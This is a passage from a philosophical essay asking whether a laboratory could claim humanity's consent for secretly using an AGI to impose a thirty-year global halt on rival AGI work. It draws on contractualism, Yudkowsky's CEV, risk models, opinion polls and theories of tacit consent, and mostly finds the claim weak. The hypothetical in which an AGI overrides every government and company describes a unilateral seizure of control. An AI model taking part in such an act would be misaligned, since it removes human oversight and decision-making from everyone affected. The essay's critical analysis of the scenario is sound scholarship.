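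The people who die in the disruption may have an even stronger objection. Beforehand, each person's risk is tiny, but somebody is certain to die. Scanlon's followers disagree about whether to weigh this as a tiny risk or as a death. If it counts as a death, a healthy twenty-year-old who loses sixty years has a stronger objection than the nephew unless the danger exceeds 75 percent.

Scanlon's test also applies to principles rather than single acts. The laboratory would need a principle such as "any group that is sincerely convinced of a coming catastrophe may impose a thirty-year halt on everyone". People have good reason to reject this principle, since sincere groups can be wrong. A principle that required outside evidence and let others end the halt would expose people to fewer mistakes.

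Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) relies on predicting how each person's wishes would develop. He describes these predictions by their spread (how uncertain they are), muddle (how far the wishes contradict themselves) and distance (how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today). The AI would act where the predicted wishes cohere, meaning that many people clearly want the same thing and few strongly oppose it. A firm preference held by 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. Preventing something takes less agreement than steering humanity into a specific future, although Yudkowsky decided while writing the essay that this rule might not belong in the AI's starting design. Where predicted wishes diverge, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide. If humanity's wishes prove too chaotic to predict, it should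 stop and call a programmer, or shut down.

The halt would prevent a catastrophe and also commit everyone to thirty years without further AGI. Preventing a catastrophe would need relatively little agreement, but the thirty-year commitment would need much more. The aim of keeping options open doesn't settle whether to impose the halt, because extinction would close every option and the halt would close an important one for a generation. A superintelligence might hold off the danger while people decided, but the laboratory in the example can only impose the whole halt or let the race go on.

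Yudkowsky also did not offer CEV as a licence for people to act on their own guesses about what others would want. He wrote that a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people are bad at it and too inclined to meddle. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, he wrote, "that settles it". In Arbital's account, CEV would come after a pivotal act, once the immediate danger has passed, and people could agree to it in advance.

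| Definition | Halt at 5 percent danger | Halt at 1 percent danger | This laboratory imposing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi | Accept | Refuse | Accept if the results are the same |
| Rawls | Accept | Accept | Refuse, if political liberties come first |
| Scanlon | The woman of forty can reject it | The woman of forty can reject it | Everyone can reject the principle |
| Yudkowsky | Depends on how far wishes cohere | Depends on how far wishes cohere | Not on its own guess about people's wishes |

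### Asking a machine what people would say

Since the laboratory has an AGI, it might ask the AGI to work out what people would agree to. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems should routinely estimate such agreements, with more computation when the stakes are high. They define the ideal agreement as the arrangement x that maximizes the product of everyone's gains:

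Δu<sub>1</sub>(x) × Δu<sub>2</sub>(x) × … × Δu<sub>N</sub>(x)

Here Δu<sub>1</sub>(x) is how much better off the first person is than they would be without an agreement, and so on for all N people. The formula makes sense only for arrangements that benefit everyone. The woman of forty loses from the halt, so by this definition humanity would not agree to it until someone compensated her.

Levine and colleagues tested four language models on stories in which a rule protects somebody who can't be reached. In one, a stranger offers Hank a million dollars to replace a flower in his absent neighbour's garden with a plastic one. Models that simulated a negotiation between the people involved gave nearly perfect answers. But the researchers had written the correct answers themselves, based on what would benefit everyone, without asking any real neighbours. The experiment therefore shows that models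 can follow the procedure, but not whether they can predict what people would accept. Levine and colleagues also consider actual bargaining especially important in new situations that involve many parties, and the halt is an extreme example.

Comparisons with real people have produced mixed results. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) trained models on Brazilians' choices between policy proposals. The models predicted further choices better than the assumption that people always side with the candidate who shares their political leaning. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used a harder test. It gave each model one person's answers to more than 500 questions, then tested these "digital twins" on 164 new ones. The twins scored 0.748 on a scale where a perfect match is 1, but a model with no personal information scored 0.734,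 and random answers scored 0.629. Across people, the correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones was only about 0.20. Two earlier studies had reported much better results, though on well-known surveys and experiments that the models may have seen in training.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested six more recent models, whose simulated Koreans differed from national surveys by 23 to 31 percentage points on average. It also simulated a 2017 deliberative poll in which South Koreans considered whether to halt the construction of two nuclear reactors. Before receiving any information, 57 percent of the panel members who took a side wanted construction to resume, and after a three-day discussion, 59 percent did. In the simulation, citizens modeled on real survey respondents' records debated the question, and with all six models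 a majority favored halting construction at the end. Anyone relying on the simulation would have concluded that informed citizens would agree to halt a technology, when actual informed citizens had chosen to continue with it.

Simulated people may also agree too readily. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) presents a website where AI agents take part in discussions on behalf of absent users. Agents that wrote from memory produced more uniform opinions than agents that had first interviewed their users on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words about "technical safety governance". An AGI would presumably predict people better than these systems do. But if it attributed its own opinion to everyone, the result would look like a consensus, and no outsider could check because the laboratory keeps its AGI secret.

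### The least that everyone would accept

The best hope for a definite claim is an agreement so minimal that the five choices hardly affect it. Arbital's example is that people would disagree about pizza toppings, but nearly all would want to avoid being turned into paperclips by an AI with a pointless goal. A method of working out people's wishes that failed to find even that agreement would probably be faulty. People do not want an AGI to kill everyone, whatever they think the odds are, and they can reach this view without special information or reasoning ability. Yudkowsky guessed that people's extrapolated wishes would be more likely to converge the more obvious the necessity was, and that this might be enough for what he called "emergency first aid".

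Such an agreement does not yet permit any specific action. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of turning a group's opinions into a single statement, and found a trade-off between a statement everyone recognizes as their own and one a policymaker could act on. People can easily recognize "Nobody should let AGI kill everyone" as their own view, but it does not specify who may stop whom, for how long or on what evidence. For the woman of forty and the people who die in the disruption, the wish to stay alive also counts against the halt.

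A defender can add just enough detail to make the agreement usable. Almost everyone would probably let someone stop a catastrophe that was about to happen, if outsiders could recognize the evidence for it, the stop killed nobody, and it lasted only until people could decide for themselves. This would be like the stop at the unsafe bridge. The woman of forty would lose months rather than decades, and a pacifist would have no killing to object to. Some people would still refuse, but the claim that humanity would agree would be reasonably definite and quite likely true. Once a stop lasts for years or kills people, and the laboratory's halt does both, whether humanity would agree depends once more on whose estimate of the danger people accept and how their disagreements are to be settled.

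## Risk models and surveys as evidence of what people would accept

Economists can use the value people place on money and years of life to estimate how much danger people would accept in return for AI's benefits, while pollsters can ask people directly what they think of AI. The results look very different, and neither economists nor pollsters were considering anything like the thirty-year halt.

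### How much risk the benefits are worth

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks when a society should keep using an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them all. His reasoning is easiest to follow for a single choice. Suppose AI would multiply a person's consumption c (what they spend in a year) by L, but with a probability d of extinction. Let u(c) be the wellbeing, or utility, that this consumption brings, with death counted as zero. The person accepts the risk if

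(1 − d) × u(Lc) ≥ u(c)

The highest acceptable risk is the level at which the chance of surviving multiplied by the wellbeing of a rich survivor, u(Lc), equals wellbeing without the AI, u(c). That level is 1 − u(c)/u(Lc).

The calculation requires an estimate of how much people value being alive compared with being richer. Jones starts from a typical American estimate of $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with forty years left, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. If today's consumption is set to 1 and the marginal utility of consumption at that level is also 1, then the utility of a year of life at today's consumption, u(1), is 6.

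The answer also depends on risk aversion, which here means how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With a risk aversion of 1, utility is logarithmic, u(c) = 6 + ln c, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount. With a risk aversion of 2, u(c) = 7 − 1/c, so utility can't exceed 7 however much people consume. With a risk aversion of 3, u(c) = 6.5 − 1/(2c²), and the limit is 6.5.

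Suppose AI makes people 55 times richer. Logarithmic utility rises from 6 to about 10, so a person would accept up to a 40 percent risk of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, utility rises only to 6.98 and the limit is 14 percent. With a risk aversion of 3, the limit is about 8 percent.

Jones's own results come from fuller models. In one, the AI raises consumption by 10 percent for every year it runs, each year carries a 1 percent risk of extinction, and society chooses when to switch it off. With logarithmic utility, society should run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer at a total risk of 33 percent. This risk is below the 40 percent in the illustration because society stops once another year is no longer worth the added risk. With a risk aversion of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent,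 society should never start the AI, even with logarithmic utility.

In Jones's other model, society faces the whole risk at once, and the economy grows by 2 percent a year even without AI. The table gives the highest acceptable risk.

| Risk aversion | Illustration: 55 times richer | Jones: 10 percent growth | Jones: 10 percent growth, half the deaths | Jones: unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
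| 1 (1.01 in Jones's model) | 40% | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 14% | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 8% | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

With a risk aversion of 2 or 3, Jones's limits on acceptable risk for wealth alone are well below those in the illustration, because people who refuse the AI still get richer, only more slowly. Longer lives raise the limits much more than wealth does. If AI halves the yearly death rate and so doubles life expectancy to 200 years, even cautious people should accept a risk of more than a quarter, because extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra consumption does.

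At the 5 percent danger supposed earlier, people with a risk aversion of 2 would narrowly refuse an AGI that brought only growth, so they might agree to a halt. They would take the risk if AGI also halved the death rate. But Jones compares using AI with never using it, while the halt lasts thirty years. If the danger had passed by then, people would give up less by agreeing to the halt than by never using AI, so they might agree at a lower level of danger than his limits suggest.

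Jones also expects poor people to accept bigger gambles than rich people, since extra consumption is worth more to them. The leaders of an AI laboratory are presumably rich, so if they judged by their own caution, they would overestimate how readily most of the world would give up AGI.

The model has serious weaknesses as evidence of agreement. Jones calculates what a planner who adds up everyone's welfare should do, not what each person would accept. Economists get estimates like the $10 million largely from the extra pay workers demand for slightly more dangerous jobs. Someone who takes a one-in-ten-thousand risk for higher wages has not shown what they would accept for a one-in-ten risk to themselves, their children and everyone else. Jones notes that his model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction like the death of 10 percent of the population, and that many people would be more cautious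 about extinction.

### Who would wait, and for how long

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people already alive. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die of something. The average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then increase the average person's life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction was below 97 percent (1 − 40/1,400). If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

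Waiting may be better still, if safety research reduces the danger in the meantime. In Bostrom's basic model the best delay, in years, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m<sub>0</sub> + r)/(m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)]

Here p is the initial risk and r is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rate is m<sub>0</sub> before superintelligence and m<sub>1</sub> after it. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best not to wait. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait for the average person is 9.4 years.

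The same formula gives very different delays for other life expectancies. If the woman of forty in the halt example has ten years to live, she should wait about four months. Her newborn nephew, with eighty years ahead of him, should wait about fifteen years. Neither would choose thirty years. Bostrom concludes that, other things being equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure.

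Discounting, which means caring less about a year of life the further off it is, can change the answer. If the risk is 50 percent and falls by only 1 percent a year, then without discounting the average person should launch immediately. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, they should wait 29 years, almost as long as the halt. But if life after superintelligence would be twice as good as life now, they should launch immediately even at that discount rate. A defender of the halt could therefore use Bostrom's model to justify waiting thirty years, but only by choosing numbers that other people have no particular reason to accept.

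Bostrom's model also makes waiting worthwhile only if the danger falls. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have a finished AGI to study, so he favours reaching AGI quickly and then perhaps pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. Under the halt, only the laboratory would have an AGI to study. Bostrom finds a voluntary pause by the leading developer relatively attractive, partly because it ends when a competitor catches up. The halt would instead bind the competitors, and nobody could end it.

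In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that in the paper's surgery analogy, a planner decides on the operation and the patient's own preferences play no part. People may want their children to have happy lives, or want to live in a world they understand, and years of life do not measure either. Another reader pointed out that radical life extension repels many people, religious or not. Bostrom agreed that people have preferences beyond those he counts, and defended the calculation as one component of a more complex view. He also acknowledges in the paper that what serves people's interests may differ from what they say they want. For example, Bostrom's reasoning implies that the mathematician Olle Häggström, at 58, should be less willing to wait than a younger person. But in *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for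 speed abhorrent and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65.

Bostrom's readers also disagreed about how to find out what people care about. One thought most people care strongly about humanity's future. Another replied that almost every measure seems to show the opposite, since birth rates are falling and people have preferred cheap fossil fuels to preventing climate change. That is some evidence that people give distant generations little weight in everyday decisions, but it hardly shows that they would risk extinction. A couple who want no children may still be horrified by the idea that nobody will have any.

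### What people tell pollsters

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. The AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 adults in late September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 percent called its development "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) adds that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought it too fast. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) gives a similar figure of 63 percent for February, with 16 percent not sure and 19 percent content with the pace.

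People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting to stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a national poll of adults, released on September 30, in which 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Asked to choose among four views of what American AI companies should do, 30 percent of respondents wanted them to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

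Only 30 percent of Americans in Quinnipiac's poll chose a stop, and that stop would end once somebody could evaluate the systems' safety, whereas the laboratory's halt would not. A defender of the halt could add Quinnipiac's other figure to reach 77 percent, but that total counts everyone who wants restraint, including people who did not choose a stop.

Answers about trust are more direct evidence against the laboratory. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Governments are not especially trusted either. In an AP-NORC poll, 39 percent said neither party could be trusted to handle AI well. In a Fox News poll of December 2025, 8 in 10 voters favoured developing AI carefully, but voters split over who should oversee it, with 28 percent choosing the technology industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president.

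Of these questions, that one comes closest to asking who may decide, though not very close. A voter who wants the industry to oversee itself has not said that one company may shut down the others. To test the laboratory's claim, pollsters would have to describe the halt, including who would impose it and what people would lose.

Opinion also changes. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. A poll taken on the day of the halt would therefore be weak evidence of what people would accept ten years into it.

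Treating American opinion as humanity's is risky. Only about 4 percent of the world's people live in the United States, and in a survey of 25 countries that Pew published in October 2025, about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 16 percent of South Koreans and a median of 34 percent across the countries. The survey measured feelings about AI in general, so it does not show how many people anywhere would accept a halt.

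The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, calls for a ban on building superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people have signed, but they are a self-selected group rather than a representative sample, and signing a call for a ban does not authorize a private company to impose one. A defender of the halt might argue that if developers need the public's consent to take the risk, nobody needs consent to stop them. That is plausible when stopping them harms only the people who are imposing the risk, but the halt also harms the woman of forty and the people who die in the disruption, who were endangering nobody.

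### A hundred people and several months

People's quick answers to a pollster may differ from what they would say after careful thought. To find out, one participant in an online exchange about consent to AI development proposed choosing a hundred literate English speakers at random, giving them several months to read and to question experts, and then asking how much risk of violent disempowerment is worth accepting for faster AI. He asked his opponent, who supports faster development, whether he would change his mind if the panel strongly disagreed with him.

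The opponent doubted that it would. He thinks consent makes sense for individuals but not for a whole society, which never agreed to agriculture or the industrial revolution either, so he prefers to weigh harms and benefits for the people now alive. He thinks a panel would mostly reveal its members' views on difficult factual and moral questions, which people think about very differently from their own lives. He also argued that several months would be too short, since we rely on people with PhDs to design vaccine policy, not on citizens who have read about vaccines for a few months. He predicted that the panel would largely defer to experts and let AI continue at about its present pace, perhaps a little slower and with more regulation.

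He is right that a panel's verdict mixes judgments of fact with preferences, but the organizers could reduce this problem by asking for separate answers at several levels of danger. His comparison with vaccines is weaker, because experts can measure how often a vaccine causes harm, but their expertise doesn't qualify them to decide how much danger other people should accept for a longer or richer life.

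His opponent suspected that he relied almost entirely on his own guess about what people's behaviour reveals, and would do so even if they studied his argument and rejected it. If so, his argument does not really depend on what people would agree to. Nor would a laboratory's case for its halt if the laboratory dismissed every panel that opposed it.

A favourable verdict from a panel of a hundred people would not settle the matter. The result could easily be off by ten percentage points, and a panel held in English would exclude more than four-fifths of the world's population. More importantly, nobody has authorized the panel to consent for them, so its answer is only evidence of what others might say. It would still be better evidence than a model or a quick poll, and it could be gathered before an emergency. A university could convene panels in many countries now and ask whether one company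 may ever halt AGI for everyone, and for how long. This would not reveal any laboratory's plan, so the need for secrecy does not justify going without this evidence.

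## Tacit consent and the conditions under which silence counts

Suppose the laboratory announces the halt once it is complete, and a year later most people have said nothing about it. They go to work, use the AI systems that still run, and hold no large protests. A defender of the halt might then stop guessing what humanity would have agreed to and argue that people have accepted it by their silence. Philosophers have mostly discussed this kind of argument when writing about the duty to obey a government.

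### Roads, land and the sleeping passenger

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1690) starts from the claim that people are naturally free, so only their own consent can subject them to a government. Since few people give it expressly, Locke also relied on tacit consent. He thought that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to obey its laws, whether they own land there, lodge for a week or merely travel on the highway, so in effect being in the country is enough. His reasoning is clearest for land. The founders of a state put their land under its jurisdiction, so whoever later buys or inherits that land takes it on the same condition.

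In Locke's account, this obligation lasts only as long as the enjoyment does. A landowner who sells their land may join another state or help found a new one on unoccupied land. Living quietly under a country's laws does not make someone a permanent member, because that requires an express promise. This account gives the laboratory little help, since the halt covers the whole Earth and nobody can end their obligation by leaving. The laboratory also owns neither the roads people use nor the land they live on.

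David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract*, replied that a poor peasant has no free choice to leave his country when he knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages. Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who does not consent to the captain's authority by staying, since he "must leap into the ocean, and perish, the moment he leaves her". Hume also thought that people can consent tacitly only if they believe the matter depends on their choice. His best example of tacit consent was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its government and laws. People living under the thirty-year halt are much more like the man on the ship, though the halt lasts far longer than a usual voyage.

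A formal choice to stay or leave may not solve Hume's problem. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates imagines the laws of Athens telling each young man that he may take his property and go if he dislikes them. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, doubted that even this would turn staying into consent, because most people value home, family and friends above everything else and cannot take them along. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) describes Harry Beran's proposal that states openly ask their members whether they accept the duty to obey. Those who refused could leave, secede or move to a territory reserved for dissenters. The laboratory could not offer such a territory, because an AGI built there would endanger everyone else, so the halt works only if nobody can opt out.

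Locke's version also has the odd implication that people consent even to the worst governments by living under them. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin asked why Locke stressed consent at all if it included everything people do. She concluded that in his theory the duty to obey really comes from the quality of the government. Simmons defended Locke's consistency by comparing consent with promises. A promise to help a friend commit murder does not bind. A promise to give him half one's income does, and the promise is what creates the duty to pay. Consent might likewise be necessary for political obligation without always being sufficient. That answers Pitkin, but it does not show that travelling on a road is a way of consenting. A laboratory that counted whatever people did as agreement to its halt would really be relying on the merits of the halt.

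Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, offers a more modest reading of Locke, on which tacit consent is a reasonable presumption that someone actually consented, and evidence can rebut it. On this reading, anyone could rebut the presumption that they had accepted the halt by saying they had not.

### A meeting moved to Tuesday

Simmons thinks tacit consent is fairly common outside politics. He set out its conditions in "Tacit Consent and Political Obligation" (1976), which he revised for his book. He thinks consent has to be intentional, but that a person can give it by staying silent, which binds them as fully as saying yes.

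In his example, the chairman of a company's board announces that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday at eight instead of on Thursday, and that attendance will be mandatory. He asks, "Any objections?" Nobody speaks. The members have now given him a right to move the meeting, which he did not have before, and have taken on a duty to attend. Simmons thinks silence has this effect only under five conditions:

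1. It is clear that the situation calls for consent, and the person knows this.
2. There is a definite and reasonably long period for objecting, and the person knows how to object.
3. The person knows when that period ends.
4. The means of objecting are reasonable and fairly easy.
5. Objecting does not have extremely harmful consequences for the person.

The first three conditions exclude people who stay silent because they misunderstand the situation, the procedure or the deadline. Simmons illustrates the others with more unusual examples of meetings. If members could object only by doing a perfect back handspring, their silence would not count as consent, because most of them could not do one. It would also not count if the chairman had every objector dismissed and imprisoned. But a member who is merely nervous about speaking, or afraid of losing a lift to the station, still consents by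 staying silent.

| Condition | Before the halt | After the halt |
|---|---|---|
| People know that their consent is at issue | No | Only if the laboratory asks them |
| There is a period for objecting, and people know how | No | Possible |
| People know the deadline | No | Possible |
| Objecting is easy | No | Possible for most adults |
| Objecting is not too costly | Nobody has anything to object to yet | Doubtful for some people |

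The laboratory's secrecy rules out tacit consent before the halt. Most people's silence after Yudkowsky's essay made the idea of a pivotal act public in 2022 doesn't count as consent either. Most people had never heard of the idea, and nobody had asked them whether to let this laboratory carry one out. Some of those who had heard of it, including Critch, objected.

The philosopher T. R. Edward adapts the board-meeting example to dispute the requirement that people be aware of what is going on. Dropping it seems fair in some cases. A member who covers her ears during announcements, knowing that silence will bind her, can hardly complain about the new date. But the people affected by the halt did not choose to be ignorant, since the laboratory kept the plan from them.

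The same conditions apply to companies racing to build AGI. Someone who uses a chatbot without complaint has not agreed to a risk of extinction, since no company asked them to accept it and refusing to use the chatbot would not have removed the risk.

After the halt, the laboratory could explain it in every major language, invite objections for a year and publish the deadline. Many adults would then know what their silence meant, but small children and people born after the deadline would not.

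The risks of objecting are harder to deal with. The laboratory has just shown that it can override every government and company on Earth, so people may fear it even if it threatens nobody. A teacher who would only feel awkward about complaining could still consent by silence, as the nervous board member does. The owner of a rival company, whose work the laboratory has already stopped, has more serious reasons to be afraid. An independent body could collect anonymous objections, but people would have to trust that a laboratory with an AGI could not identify who wrote them.

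The halt would stay in place whatever people answered, even if the consultation met all five conditions. The philosopher Michael Huemer, as summarized on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, holds that explicit dissent must be able to block implied consent. He adds that an act indicates agreement only if the person believes they could stay out of the agreement by not doing it. A guest who stays at a party after the host has said that anyone staying must help tidy up has agreed to help, because they could have gone home instead. People who objected to the halt would still have to live under it.

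A board member who objects may also be outvoted and have to come on Tuesday, but that member joined the board knowing how it makes decisions, and the objection might have persuaded the others. The people affected by the halt never joined the laboratory, and no objection can end the halt. Those who stayed silent could at most give up their complaint about what the laboratory had done, which would be retrospective consent rather than permission.

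### Four people who say nothing

In Review of Democracy's *Listening for Silences* (2023), the political theorist Michael Freeden points out that silence can signal tacit consent, holding back or simmering resentment. After the halt, an engineer at a rival company might say nothing because she is afraid. A farmer might never have heard of it. The woman of forty might hate the halt but see no point in objecting to something nobody can reverse, and a shopkeeper might not care about AI. Anyone who measured acceptance by counting protesters would count all four as accepting the halt.

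One way to tell them apart is to ask what each would do if a single circumstance changed. The engineer might speak up if someone protected her, the farmer if someone told him, and the woman if objections could shorten the halt. If so, they were silent out of fear, ignorance and resignation, not agreement. The shopkeeper would still say nothing, because he is indifferent. His silence is not consent either, since nobody has asked him, but it could be if somebody had. A board member who doesn't care which day the meeting falls on still agrees to Tuesday by staying silent. In *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, a summary of Simmons's article, a member who keeps quiet because it would be embarrassing to be the lone dissenter also agrees.

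For Simmons, consent is an act and not an attitude, so people can consent to what they dislike and approve of something without consenting to it. A columnist who praises the halt every week has shown that she would probably have consented if the laboratory had asked her. Simmons describes such behaviour as implying consent, but denies that it is consent. Her praise is good evidence of hypothetical consent, which is a weaker basis for the laboratory's claim.

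Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, tries to rescue tacit consent by defining it as the absence of active dissent rather than as residence, so people can withhold consent without emigrating. For the halt, though, this would work only with some way of discounting the silence of people who are afraid, uninformed or resigned. Otherwise, the more frightening a group was, the more easily it would obtain consent. Owners of rival companies would also dissent actively from the first day.

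### Accepting the benefits

The most promising defence of the laboratory is that, if the danger was real, everyone alive after the halt owes their life partly to it and continues to benefit from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses Peter Steinberger, who counts calling the fire department, using a public library and sending children to a public school as active participation in the state, and so as consent to it. A defender could similarly count making thirty-year plans that depend on the world's survival as consent to the halt. But people would be living under the halt whether or not they made such plans, so by Huemer's test the plans do not indicate agreement.

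Simmons thinks that Locke and his successors confused consent with other sources of obligation, one of which is fair play. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart stated the principle in 1955: when people restrict their liberty under the rules of a joint enterprise, those who benefit from their restraint owe them similar restraint. Simmons gives the example of a neighbourhood with polluted water, where the residents vote to dig and maintain a well. One man votes against it and refuses to contribute, but then takes water every night. Even if he shouted each time that he would never consent, he would owe his share, because he has accepted the benefit.

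Robert Nozick objected that this principle would let people impose obligations on others simply by doing them favours. He imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and assign every adult a day on which to entertain the rest. He thought that someone who had sometimes opened a window to listen would not have to give up a day when their turn came. Simmons answers that this person received the benefit but did not accept it. To accept a benefit, one must either try to get it or take it willingly and knowingly. When people cannot easily avoid a benefit, such as national defence, they take it willingly only if they think it is worth what they must contribute in return, and knowingly only if they understand that it comes from a cooperative scheme.

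Nobody on Earth could avoid the safety the halt provides. Some people would think it worth what they would give up, but the woman of forty might prefer to run the risk and keep her chance of a cure. She resembles a tenant in another of Simmons's examples, who enjoys his neighbours' gardening but would rather live in an ugly neighbourhood than give up his free time to help. Simmons admits that many people would call this tenant a free rider, but thinks they are mistaken.

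George Klosko's version of fair play suits the laboratory better, because it does not require anyone to accept the benefit. He thinks people owe their share if the benefit is worth the burden it places on them, it is indispensable for a satisfactory life, and the scheme distributes its benefits and burdens fairly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* describes a man who refuses to join his neighbours' scheme for mutual protection because it is too burdensome. It seems wrong for him to enjoy the safety they provide without contributing. Survival is about as indispensable as a benefit can be. But the halt is worth the burden to everyone only if the danger was great enough, and its burdens fall very unevenly, since several thousand people die and the laboratory keeps the only AGI.

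Fair play also requires a joint enterprise, and the halt is not one, because the laboratory stopped the rival companies without their cooperation. Since nobody can build an AGI during the halt, nobody can owe others restraint in building one. Even if people did owe something for their safety, a duty to contribute to a scheme would not show that its founder had been entitled to impose it on them.

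The principle of fair play applies much more naturally to a treaty such as MIRI's, because a signatory that secretly kept building more powerful AI would be taking advantage of the others' restraint. A country that never signed is a harder case. Simmons would probably say that it had only received the benefit of the others' restraint. Klosko could hold that it still owed restraint if the treaty met his three conditions. His critics reply that such an obligation comes from a natural duty to help supply essential goods, not from fair play. If they are right, appealing to the benefits people enjoy does not help the laboratory, because its case again depends on how great the danger was and whether the halt was a reasonable response.

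## Acquiescence to an accomplished fact in law and politics

Strategists would call the halt an accomplished fact, or *fait accompli*, meaning a change that someone imposes before others can respond. According to *Salami Tactics* (2021), the other side must then decide whether to accept the change or try to reverse it. Many governments and citizens do neither openly and do not object. Such acquiescence may or may not express agreement, and courts have had to decide its legal effect, especially in disputes over territory and after coups.

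### Silence between governments

The temple of Preah Vihear stands on a cliff at the border between Cambodia and Thailand. In 1904 France, which then ruled Cambodia, agreed with Siam (now Thailand) that the border there should follow the watershed. In 1908 Siam received a map, drawn by French officers, that put the temple in Cambodia. Thailand later argued that the true watershed put the temple on its side, and that it had never accepted the map.

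In the *Case Concerning the Temple of Preah Vihear* (1962), the International Court of Justice found that the French map of the border was not binding at first. But Siam's interior minister, Prince Damrong, had thanked the French for it and asked for fifteen more copies for his provincial governors. The Court held that the circumstances "called for some reaction" if Siam disagreed, and cited a Latin maxim that people who stay silent seem to consent if they ought to have spoken and could have. Siam also did not protest in 1930, when a French official received Damrong at the temple under the French flag. In 1947 Thailand complained to an international commission about other parts of the border but not this one. The Court awarded the temple to Cambodia by nine votes to three.

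The Court added that even if Siam had not accepted the map in 1908, Thailand could no longer say so, because it had enjoyed a stable border for fifty years and France and Cambodia had relied on its acceptance. Lawyers call this estoppel, and it does not require anyone to have agreed. Similarly, someone who defends the halt by arguing that people have relied on it for too long to object is no longer claiming that they consented.

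Simmons thinks silence counts as consent only if people know that their consent is at issue. The Court was stricter. Thailand pleaded that only minor officials had seen the maps, but the Court found that ministers had seen them too, and that if Siam had left them to minor officials, it would have done so at its own risk. That standard is reasonable for a government, which has officials to examine maps, but it would be unreasonable for a farmer who has never heard of the halt.

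In the International Court of Justice's *Sovereignty over Pedra Branca/Pulau Batu Puteh, Middle Rocks and South Ledge* (2008), Malaysia lost an island that had once belonged to Johor, a sultanate that later became part of Malaysia. Britain had built a lighthouse on the island, and Singapore later ran it and acted as the island's owner. The Malaysian Insight's *A lesson from Pulau Batu Puteh* lists the facts that weighed against Malaysia. Johor and its successors took no action there for at least a century after 1850, Malaysian officials visited only with Singapore's permission, and Malaysia's maps showed the island as Singapore's. A Johor official had written in 1953 that Johor did not claim to own it.

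Some judges thought this was too little. *Joint dissenting opinion of Judges Simma and Abraham* argued that Britain and Singapore had never asserted sovereignty clearly and publicly enough for anyone to infer agreement from Malaysia's silence. *Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Dugard* said it was difficult to understand the majority's legal basis for finding that sovereignty over the island had passed to Singapore.

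In 2018 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted a similar test for customary law, the unwritten rules that states come to accept as binding. Under this test, states' failure to react to a practice over time may be evidence that they accept it as law, but only if they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction.

Silence about the use of force is especially hard to interpret. *Quantum of Silence* (Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum, 2019) defines silence as the lack of a publicly discernible response to a legal position or to conduct that reflects one. It finds that most of what states do and say about the use of force meets with silence, and concludes that no amount of silence has a clear legal effect. A government may keep quiet because it agrees, because it needs the attacker's trade, or because it has no stake in the dispute. If most governments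 said nothing about the halt, their silence would be poor evidence that they accepted a general rule allowing private groups to take such action.

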